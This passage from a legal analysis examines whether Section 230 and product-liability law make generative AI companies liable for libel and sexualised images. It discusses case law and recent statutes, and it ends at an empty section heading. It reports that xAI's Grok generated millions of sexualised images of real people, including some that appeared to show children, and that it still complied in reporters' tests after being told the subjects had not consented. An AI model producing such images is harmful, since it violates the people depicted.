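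A score for the harmful clause could still be useful evidence. OpenAI at first claimed that Riehl had misused ChatGPT, and a low human share of the accusation against Walters would have counted against that claim. But anyone who has the full conversation can usually tell without a score whether the user supplied the accusation. American courts already consider a similar question when they ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes content unlawful.

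The measure might be more useful when there are too many conversations for people to read. A deployer could have reviewers mark the harmful clauses in a sample of reported outputs, then automatically score the human share of each clause. If most clauses had a high human share, the deployer would have reason to examine users' requests more closely. Many low scores would suggest that the system was inventing the harmful claims itself, although the deployer would still have to check for leading questions and memorised text.

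## How Section 230 separates hosts from creators of content

Section 230 protects an online service from claims over content that other people provide, but not from claims over content the service helps to create. For almost thirty years, American courts have therefore had to decide which online content to attribute to users and which to companies.

### The words of the statute

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars US courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that several parties can be providers of the same sentence, so a company that helped to create it has no protection, even if a user did most of the work.

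Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, a company that ran an online message board. The court held that Prodigy could be liable for its users' libels because deleting some distasteful posts had made it a publisher. Critics pointed out that Prodigy would have been safer if it had deleted nothing.

Section 230 gives hosts stronger protection than a newspaper or a German search company has. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court protected AOL from liability even for its delay in removing false messages about a man. If Section 230 covered a chatbot's false accusation against a teacher, the company could ignore the teacher's complaint without becoming liable.

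Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law or copyright, and it protects only online services. Henderson and colleagues think these include chatbots offered over the internet, but perhaps not a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer.

### What a service can add without losing protection

In 1999, someone in Berlin posted a fake profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on Matchmaker, a dating site. The profile included her home address and suggested she wanted a one-night stand. She received a threatening fax and stayed away from home with her son for months.

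In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003), an impostor had created a profile by filling in Matchmaker's questionnaire, which included menus of possible answers, some of them sexually suggestive. The trial judge thought that writing the questionnaire made the company a provider of part of the content. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the impostor had chosen the answers and no profile had any content until a user created it. Matchmaker had published the address and the most explicit comments exactly as the impostor typed them. The court added that even if Matchmaker had provided some of the content, it would be liable only for the information it created. Courts therefore look at who created the harmful part of a text rather than at the company's share of the whole.

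Five years later, an eleven-judge panel of the same court ruled against Roommates.com, a site that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Fair housing groups argued that these questions were discriminatory. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, or a search system that used the answers, because the company had designed both. It did protect a comments box in which users could write what they liked.

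This ruling established the material contribution test, under which a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. The judges said a website can correct a user's spelling or shorten a post without losing protection, but not delete the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a piece of art, because even that small edit creates an accusation that could be defamatory.

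Roommates.com still won in 2012, when the court held that the housing discrimination law didn't cover people's choice of roommates. A company that loses Section 230's protection only has to defend itself on other grounds.

The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, ruled on Accusearch, a company that sold confidential telephone records online. Accusearch argued that it had created nothing, since the records came from telephone companies. The court answered that developing something can also mean making it visible or usable, as when somebody develops a photograph.

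The Accusearch court didn't want its broad reading of "development" to cover every website, so it also interpreted the word "responsible". It reasoned that a company that builds a highway isn't responsible for a bank robber's escape along it, and that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages" what is offensive about it. Accusearch did so by inviting requests for confidential phone records and paying researchers to get them, knowing that they used fraud or other illegal means.

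The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which AOL had bought stock prices from a supplier and some were wrong. AOL kept its protection because it hadn't asked for the errors. A chatbot company could argue that it doesn't ask for errors either. But AOL's supplier was another content provider, and when a chatbot generates a false account of a crime, there may be no other provider that supplied it.

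In the Ninth Circuit's *Kimzey v. Yelp!* (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp's star ratings turned users' reviews into the company's own content. No reviewer wrote the average rating, but the court considered it user-generated data because Yelp only combined users' ratings into one number. The court called the rating system a kind of neutral tool, in a passage quoted in Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Criticizes Attempts to Plead Around Section 230*. It also held that distributing the reviews to Google did not make Yelp their creator.

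Google's own contribution was more troubling in the Sixth Circuit's *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found an extract in which the words "indecency with a child" ran into the title of his lawsuit. The words came from an unrelated case next to his in a collection of Texas rulings. He sued Google for $19.2 trillion. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Rejects Trillion Dollar Case Against Google* notes that Google's software had done some automated editing, but the court still protected Google.

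That ruling was generous to Google, because the extract was misleading in a way that the full page was not. It is hard to reconcile with the example of the deleted "not", except that the editor in that example changes the meaning on purpose. But every word of the extract about O'Kroley came from somebody else's page, while a generator's output often can't be traced to a page like that.

### Whether a generator's output comes from someone else

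Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question of AI output at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He observed that AI generates poetry and polemics, which go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and said that such output is not protected. He made the remark as part of a question about YouTube, asking the lawyer to assume it was right, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

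Gorsuch's list comes from the statute, which defines one kind of covered service as software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A company could argue that a chatbot digests content when it summarises web pages. But this definition only determines who can ask for protection, and the company must still show that the harmful content came from someone else.

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it doesn't protect generated content. He told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that the law protects a service only if it didn't help create or develop the content (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). A legislator's opinion 27 years after the law passed doesn't bind a court, but it fits the statute's words "in part" well.

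Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the best-known argument for protecting generative AI companies under Section 230 in 2023. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user asks. Courts protect search engines, which also use algorithms to select and rearrange other people's words. On this argument, the content comes from the training data and the user's request, and the company only supplies a tool for combining them.

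The argument for protection is most convincing when the user asks for a particular lie, because the lie then comes from the user, and much less convincing when the system invents one. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* argues that a company can't claim to have remixed existing information if the false statement had never existed in any form. Learning from other people's text is also a weak reason for protection, since human reporters learn to write by reading, and nobody attributes their libels to the authors they read.

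Section 230 doesn't always protect companies that work with other people's information. According to Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), a court held that LiveRamp, which sells files on people, was a content provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating or developing them.

Miers has since changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express "the developers' own editorial framing", so the companies are at least partial creators and Section 230 doesn't protect them. She now expects generative AI will need a new kind of immunity. She finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

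Brown also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself counts as the other content provider. Treating the system as the author would then give the company a complete defence, and Volokh has pointed out that the victim would have nobody to sue. But the statute requires a provider to be a "person or entity", and software that can't own property or appear in court is probably neither.

A deployer that rents its model from a developer can make this argument more strongly, because the developer is clearly a separate entity. Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 likely protects Hugging Face when it hosts a chatbot built on other companies' models, but may not protect the models' creators. The argument is weaker for a deployer that writes detailed standing instructions or chooses the sources for the answers, because it has helped develop those answers.

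### Four designs and a problem with safety training

Henderson and colleagues reject a single rule for all generators, because designs differ in how much of the output comes from other people.

A baseline model has learned only to continue text. It composes new sentences, so Section 230 is unlikely to protect most of its output. The law might protect a passage that the model reproduces from its training data, or material that it copies from examples in the user's request.

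A quote-only system shows passages from existing pages word for word. This is close to what Google did in *O'Kroley*, and it has the best chance of protection. But Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. Every word came from the website, but the system caused the danger by leaving out the warning. They think a court might refuse to protect this, though *O'Kroley* would give the company a reasonable argument.

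A retrieval-based system finds relevant pages and writes an answer based on them. A court would have to separate what the pages contain from what the system added, much as the Munich court did with Google's AI Overview. Showing the sources doesn't necessarily help the company, and may make an invented claim more harmful because readers assume the cited page supports it.

A feedback-trained model learns from people's ratings or from examples of good answers. Ratings that users give without the company's direction may count as content from someone else. But if the company pays contractors to write examples, the model's output begins to look like speech the company commissioned for its own product.

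Henderson and colleagues call the result a conundrum. A company that repeats other people's posts encouraging suicide might be protected, while a company that trains its model to avoid such material might lose its protection and be liable whenever the training fails. Prodigy was in much the same position in 1995, and Congress passed Section 230 to change that.

They look for a solution in a less familiar part of the statute, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, whoever created it. They argue that a company's honest efforts to remove false speech should never increase its liability. They accept that courts would probably not extend this protection to everything written by a model the company has carefully shaped. Volokh and another law professor, Adam Candeub, read "objectionable" more narrowly, in a way that might exclude falsehoods.

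The conundrum is probably less serious for chatbot companies than it sounds. If the new sentences a baseline model generates are already unprotected, the company loses very little by making the model safer. The material contribution test also concerns what makes the particular output unlawful. A contractor who writes a sample answer declining to gossip has not contributed to a false accusation that the model generates later. The incentive is stronger for a company choosing between a quote-only system and a generator, because it could lose protection by choosing the generator.

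A company whose generative system relies heavily on particular sources has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection but a weaker fair use defense under copyright law.

### Bouck and Suddeth

The first important rulings on generative tools concerned advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. He alleged that Meta's tools had changed the advertisements' appearance to attract more attention. A federal court in California accepted that this could contribute enough to the advertisements to take Meta outside Section 230, but did not yet decide whether the allegation was true.

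On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court decided two cases about "pump and dump" schemes, in which criminals buy cheap shares, persuade the public to buy them too, and sell once the price has risen. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* compares the two rulings.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into a fraud. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text, images and video to promote an advertiser's message. If an advertiser wants to promise enormous weekly returns, for example, the tool produces advertisements with that promise and whatever else it predicts will be effective.

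Meta relied on *Carafano*, but Seeborg rejected the comparison because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements. He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced them without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". His reasoning directly counters the argument that a generator's output belongs to whoever requested it.

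In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing investments. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. Seeborg ruled that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and Meta had provided neutral tools that helped spread them. He distinguished *Bouck* because the plaintiffs there had accused Meta of helping to make the advertisements.

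The same judge ruled in both cases on the same day, and the alleged frauds were similar, so the comparison shows how much depends on who wrote the content. But it rests on allegations, and nobody had established which words the tool wrote in *Bouck* or whether it had also worked on the advertisements in *Suddeth*. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that *Bouck* doesn't bind other courts. Its most immediate effect may be that plaintiffs' lawyers look for a generative tool to mention in their complaints.

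Goldman suggests that the *Bouck* ruling may leave anything new in a model's output outside Section 230. That would go further than the material contribution test. Under that test, if a scammer types a false promise and the tool only makes the sentence livelier, the falsehood still comes from the scammer, but if the tool adds a guarantee that nobody can lose money, it has contributed a falsehood of its own. Seeborg didn't need the broader reading because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool generated false statements.

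Other courts might not have protected Meta in *Suddeth* either. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts several appeals court rulings on recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit in New York protected Facebook when its algorithm suggested terrorist content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit in Philadelphia refused to protect TikTok for recommending a video of a dangerous challenge to a child. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a company can be responsible for choosing what to show someone, even if it created none of the content.

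Seeborg also considered what Meta knew. Meta said that its software had reviewed the advertisements and no human had looked at them, which he found "confounding" because Meta had decided to use software for the job. Goldman objects that he dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a machine can be said to know something. The objection is fair, but so is Seeborg's worry that a company could avoid knowing about fraud by automating its checks. His approach might help a private person who accuses a chatbot company of carelessness, but it would help a public figure much less, because a public figure has to prove actual malice.

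But on 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. To get past Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped create the false advertisements. This made the case about Meta's own false statements, which the 1998 law covers. If the plaintiffs had instead said that the statements did not affect their decision to buy, their case would have failed for that reason. In July another judge agreed and applied the same law to two similar lawsuits.

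People suing over libels or sexual images don't face that particular obstacle, so the March ruling could still be useful to them.

### The Ninth Circuit's August ruling

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided on 10 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges made it harder for companies to end lawsuits early. The case combines thousands of lawsuits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. A trial judge had found that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately.

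A defendant usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal. A defendant who claims immunity from suit, which is a right not to go through a trial, can appeal earlier because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. The judges held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, so they had no power to hear Meta's appeal yet.

Meta had pointed to a line in Section 230 that says "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges thought this line only gave Section 230 priority over those laws. They noted that Congress had used much more explicit language when it wanted to spare people a trial, as in an antitrust statute that mentions the burden of gathering evidence and going to trial.

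EFF, a digital rights group, replied that courts shouldn't treat words in a statute as redundant if they can avoid it. It also objected that the Ninth Circuit had repeatedly described Section 230 as an immunity from suit over two decades. In *Carafano*, for example, the court concluded that Congress intended to give services like Matchmaker "immunity from suit". The 2026 panel admitted that the court had used "immunity" somewhat loosely, but said the court had never had to decide the point. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticized this as dismissive.

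The critics have a good practical point, because a small company may not be able to afford a lawsuit that it would eventually win. But the ruling doesn't stop a trial judge from dismissing a case under Section 230 at the beginning, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. Companies can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, although Meta had tried that once and failed.

Under the ruling, a generative AI company in Meta's position in *Bouck* will probably have to hand over evidence before it can appeal. That evidence could include records of what the user typed and what the system added, which the plaintiffs need to prove a material contribution. Appeals courts may also take longer to provide guidance, since fewer Section 230 disputes will reach them early.

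As of early December 2026, no appellate court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. The libel rulings in the Walters and Starbuck cases rested on other grounds. Trial courts seem to be moving away from granting that protection. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a summary of an article by two of the firm's lawyers, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. Some claims avoid the statute altogether because, as Quinn Emanuel notes, they concern a product's design and not the publication of information.

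### Proposals to change the statute

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make clear that Section 230 does not give AI companies immunity from civil or criminal liability for content their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it, according to Fortune (2025), and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has continued to call for repealing all of Section 230.

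These proposals would affect different companies. If courts already consider generators to be creators, the 2023 bill would mostly have confirmed existing law and spared claimants from having to argue the point. Full repeal would also remove protection from websites that only host what their users post, including pictures that users made with another company's generator.

Brown opposes even the narrower exclusion. She argues that it would be unfair to a company whose user had manipulated the system and might lead smaller companies to withdraw useful products. Henderson and colleagues are also wary of a blanket rule, partly because it could affect other technologies that depend on Section 230.

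With an exclusion, a libelled person would still have to prove fault, which Walters failed to do. The stronger objection is the cost of defending such cases, which has grown in the western states now that companies there usually can't appeal immediately.

### The three cases under the test

The letter case is the easiest because it closely resembles the spelling example in the *Roommates.com* ruling. The user supplied the accusation of theft, and the system's corrections had nothing to do with what makes it libellous, so Section 230 should protect the company. The company might lose protection for any phrase the system rewrote under the broad reading of *Bouck*, but that would make it liable for a user's lie merely because the system improved the wording. If the system adds that the police have confirmed the theft, the company should lose protection for that claim but keep it for the rest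 of the letter.

In the photograph case, the system made the part of the picture that violates the person in it. Matchmaker's users chose their own answers, whereas this user chose only the face and the theme. The company therefore looks like a creator "in part", and the user is one too. *Bouck* supports this, since the judge did not think the scammers' requests made the resulting text theirs alone.

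The Tenth Circuit required specific encouragement, and the company could argue that it never encouraged such pictures. But the court set that requirement for a company that had helped to develop material from elsewhere, and the requirement fits poorly when the company's own system makes the offending part of the picture. If the picture shows a child, Section 230 is no defence to a federal prosecution.

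Protection also depends on where the user posts the picture. A social network that had no part in making it would normally be protected as a host. If the user posts a picture from Grok on X, xAI can't so easily claim to be only a host, because a company that helped create content isn't protected when it publishes that content. X could therefore face a claim over the picture that another network could get dismissed.

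In the accusation case, there may be no other content provider, because neither the parent nor any website made the claim. Since Section 230 is a defence, the company would normally have to show that the accusation came from someone else. It could hardly do so by pointing generally to billions of pages of training data.

The result changes if the chatbot searched the web and found the accusation in a blog post. If it quoted the post accurately, the company would have a strong claim to protection under *O'Kroley*, even after a complaint, and the teacher would have to sue the blogger. If it paraphrased the post accurately, *Kimzey* would give the company some support, because the false accusation would still have come from another person. But if the blogger had written only that parents were spreading rumours about the teacher, and the chatbot reported a conviction, the company would be responsible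 for the claim of a conviction.

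## Who could foresee and prevent the harm

Courts applying Section 230 have to decide who supplied the harmful part of an output. Many newer lawsuits and statutes focus instead on who could foresee the harm and had the means to stop it. This test of control is separate from authorship. A homeowner who leaves a pool gate open may be liable if a neighbour's child falls in, even though the homeowner didn't push the child.

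In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for carelessness as a formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

$B$ is the burden of taking the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is how serious that harm would be. Courts rarely have figures to put into the formula, but it shows why foreseeing a harm is not enough for liability, since the precaution must also be worth the burden.

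In the letter case, the user can prevent the libel simply by not writing it. To prevent it, the company would have to find out whether the neighbour stole something, or refuse to correct any letter that accuses somebody, including honest complaints. That burden is large, so the user is responsible under this test, as under the tool view. The photograph case is harder, and there is evidence about it on a very large scale from xAI's Grok.

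### The editing feature on X

xAI released its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. That month a reporter for The Verge tried the setting with Taylor Swift as the subject and got a topless video without asking for nudity. Consumer groups then asked American regulators to investigate. xAI therefore had some warning, months ahead, of what its generator could do to real people.

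In late December 2025 the company put its editing tools directly into X. According to Virginia's later complaint, as reported in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), users could alter a picture somebody else had posted and share it on the same network. Users could also send a request to Grok's public account, which posted the result as a public reply. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or even less clothing.

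On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The *New York Times* counted about 312,000 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his post and 4.4 million in the nine days after. The post may not have caused the whole increase, because the editing feature was new and news reports were drawing attention to it. But the company could see the volume rising, and the pictures were public.

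### How many images Grok made

Three estimates of the number of sexualised images received wide attention. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, examined 24 hours of posts from Grok's account in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The *New York Times* estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used an AI classifier to help sort them. About 65% of the sample were photorealistic sexualised images of people.

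| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Total | Average per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh | 24 hours | Suggestive or undressed images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| *New York Times* | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 3 million | 11,400 |

The hourly rates are closer than the totals, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each count included. CCDH sampled 20,000 images, so the sampling error on its 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way. Its estimate that 23,000 images appeared to show children is less precise. That is about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 100 images in the sample, so the sampling error is about a fifth of the estimate.

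Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. CCDH counted swimwear and other revealing clothing as sexualised, and its figures do not show how many images depicted real people who had not consented. Some users were editing pictures of themselves or inventing people. But the estimates cover only images on X, not those made privately in Grok's separate app. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of victims, though even a small fraction of it would be a large number.

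### What the company could have changed

X says that users who ask for illegal images should face the consequences, treating the request as the decisive human choice. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that the company made several earlier choices.

xAI chose Grok's training data. OpenAI had removed pornographic pictures from the data for its image generator DALL-E, and a model that has seen fewer such pictures is usually worse at making them. The company also wrote Grok's standing instructions, which are public. One of them told Grok that certain words for young people do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. Salvaggio suspects that this weakened the model's other warnings about children, which is plausible, though he did not test it.

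A company can also have a model rewrite each request to remove sexual content before the image generator receives it, and it can check the finished picture. Grok already labelled some images as sensitive and made viewers click to see them. Salvaggio points out that the company could have used the same detector to block them. Because the detector makes mistakes, and a wrong refusal does more damage to an innocent user than a wrong label, a company has a reason to set a higher threshold for blocking than for labelling. But that doesn't explain why it would block so little.

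Automatic publication is the design choice that most clearly distinguishes Grok from Photoshop. Most generators give the picture to the user, who then decides whether to share it. When users made requests in public, Grok's account published the result, and the person in the picture could find it under their own post. xAI could have removed that step without making its model less capable.

### What the restrictions changed

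On 9 January X limited requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers, although people could still use the generator for free elsewhere. A payment record makes users easier to identify, which may deter some, but it does not change what the model will generate. Virginia alleges that people continued to produce abusive images after the change.

On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Musk posted the same day that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later in the month. Competing chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined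 similar requests.

A small test by reporters that compared Grok with its competitors is good evidence that a company could do much better with the technology of the time, but it can't show how often Grok failed for the public. According to Minnesota, which xAI is suing, a declaration that xAI filed in the case describes image editing as a feature the company can selectively switch off.

The company says people deliberately got around its safeguards. Popular AI reports that X repeated this in November, adding that it had tightened its protections and works with the police. This defense may help the company where a user did defeat a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't fit a request that anyone could make in public and that Grok's account routinely carried out.

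### The lawsuits over Grok's images

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether xAI is liable for these images. In California, a group of women has filed a proposed class action over sexual images of them. In July, a federal judge let them sue under pseudonyms, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September, a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

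The separate California suit on behalf of people whose childhood photographs users turned into abuse images now has five plaintiffs, and two families in Arkansas have also sued. Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI used abusive outputs to retrain Grok (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If that proved true, the company could hardly claim to be uninvolved in its users' conduct.

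On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies, now part of SpaceX. Their central allegation is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Both states say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before it filed. Oregon also argues that offering the product without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. That claim could succeed even if the companies had promised nothing, whereas a claim about misleading assurances gives companies a reason to promise less.

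The Labour MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim in London on 3 June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She had campaigned against apps that make fake nude pictures, and after she criticised Grok, users made sexualised images of her. One video showed men drugging her before an implied assault. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer got in touch.

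Asato's lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details nobody had requested, and that its standing instructions were to assume good intent and place no restrictions on adult sexual content. The first allegation bears on authorship and the second on control. If users turned out to have asked for every detail, Asato could lose on authorship and still have a strong case on control.

*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the MP wants damages, deletion of the images, and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making more. The court had not granted any order by late October, and xAI had filed no defence when Reuters reported on the case in July. The technical measures may be awkward to design, because a system has to recognise a person to block pictures of her, which could mean keeping a record of her face.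 Refusing to sexualise any real person would avoid this problem.

### Treating the generator as a defective product

Under a common American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. A person injured by a badly designed ladder does not have to show that the manufacturer said anything. A court applying this test to a generative system would consider whether the company could have built the system more safely, without having to decide who is speaking.

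The leading case on online services is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snap's messaging app, Snapchat, had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles an hour, and one of them opened the filter shortly before the car hit a tree. All three died. Two of the families sued Snap, alleging that it knew many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour.

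The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product and Snap could have met its duty without checking or removing anything its users posted. The court said the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other people's dangerous videos. It expressed no view on whether the filter had caused the crash.

A Minnesota court reasoned similarly in March 2026 when it allowed the state's case against TikTok to proceed. The judge wrote that the state was suing over how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

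The speed filter was harmful whatever the picture showed. A generator usually does harm through the words and images it produces, so a company can object that a claim about its design is really about content. This objection came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close links to the company.

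Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she did not rule out that it was. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

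Conway accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in it, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had helped supply a component, the underlying model. A component maker can be liable for a defect even if another company sells the finished product, so this theory matters when the developer and the deployer are separate organisations.

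Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several others before trial, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed what Conway had said about speech. Her order is useful to later plaintiffs mainly as an example of how to survive a motion to dismiss.

A design claim suits the photograph case well because the alternative designs are easy to describe and competitors used some of them. The person in the picture need not have used the product, just as a pedestrian can sue over a car's defective brakes. In the accusation case, the teacher could propose a design that looks for a source before reporting a conviction. A public figure would have more difficulty. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of libel. A company would surely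 argue that the same applies to a libel claim presented as a design claim.

### Which duties statutes give to whom

Legislatures can assign duties in advance, and the recent laws on sexual images choose different parties.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK offence | The user | Making an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one |
| US Take It Down Act | Whoever publishes the image, and the platform | Publication, and removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
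| Minnesota's law | Whoever offers the tool | Letting people access, download or use it |
| EU ban | Whoever supplies or uses the tool | Systems made for such images, or offered without reasonable safeguards |

The UK offence came into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. A user can commit it by making a request, even if the generator refuses, and does not have to share anything. This matches the judgment that the user in the photograph case did wrong by making the request. But the police have to find the user, who may be abroad or anonymous. The UK has also legislated against nudification tools, though Tech Times UK reported in late October that the legislation needed further implementation.

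The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to provide a process for removing such images. The law doesn't forbid making them, so it helps only after a picture is circulating and the victim has found it. It also covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct, which leaves out most bikini pictures. Asato told WIRED that much of the material about her was not nudified, and that it was wrong because she had not consented.

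The Act is even harder to apply when a generator publishes its own output. A prosecutor might argue that xAI, as well as the user, published what Grok's account posted. But someone at the company would have to have published it knowingly. According to Salvaggio, the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks calls the application of these laws "pretty murky".

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on such tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban is too recent to have produced any decisions. Because it depends on whether there were reasonable safeguards, it is closer to Hand's formula than Minnesota's law is.

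### Why the judge left Minnesota's law in force

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, applies if a tool creates or alters an image to show an "intimate part" that the original did not show, and the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law applies even if the company tried to prevent this or the subject consented.

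On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while xAI's challenge continues, mostly because of timing and harm. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it faced no urgent threat. He weighed that against the undisputed harm to people in the pictures. He described the ban as a response to the state's conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough", as quoted in All Rise News' *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. This reasoning is about control, since the company can act before a picture exists and the police usually cannot.

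Frank left the First Amendment question for later and did not rule on Section 230. xAI does not seem to have raised Section 230, since AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as the only legal theory. In a different case, X argued that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law against sharing election deepfakes, and another judge rejected that claim (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The September ruling therefore leaves open whether a company can use Section 230 against a duty not to offer a tool. xAI appealed the same day, so the law's status could still change.

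In a *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office agreed with xAI that Grok Imagine is a tool and that users create the images. It concluded that xAI therefore has no speech at stake, and that the state may regulate the tool as it might regulate lock picks. Companies usually call a generator a tool to avoid responsibility for its output, but here the state used the same description to argue for regulating the company.

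The argument is risky for the state because, if the images are entirely the users' content, xAI could argue that Section 230 protects it as their host. Minnesota would probably give the answer from *Lemmon*, that the law concerns what the company built and offered, not what it published.

The state's lawyers also explained why they did not want to rely on punishing users. They argued that laws against sharing the images respond to the harm without stopping it at its source. Three women told legislators that a man they had trusted made sexual images of them, and that he had more than 80 other victims. An anti-violence group told the legislature that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is.

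### Models that users download and run themselves

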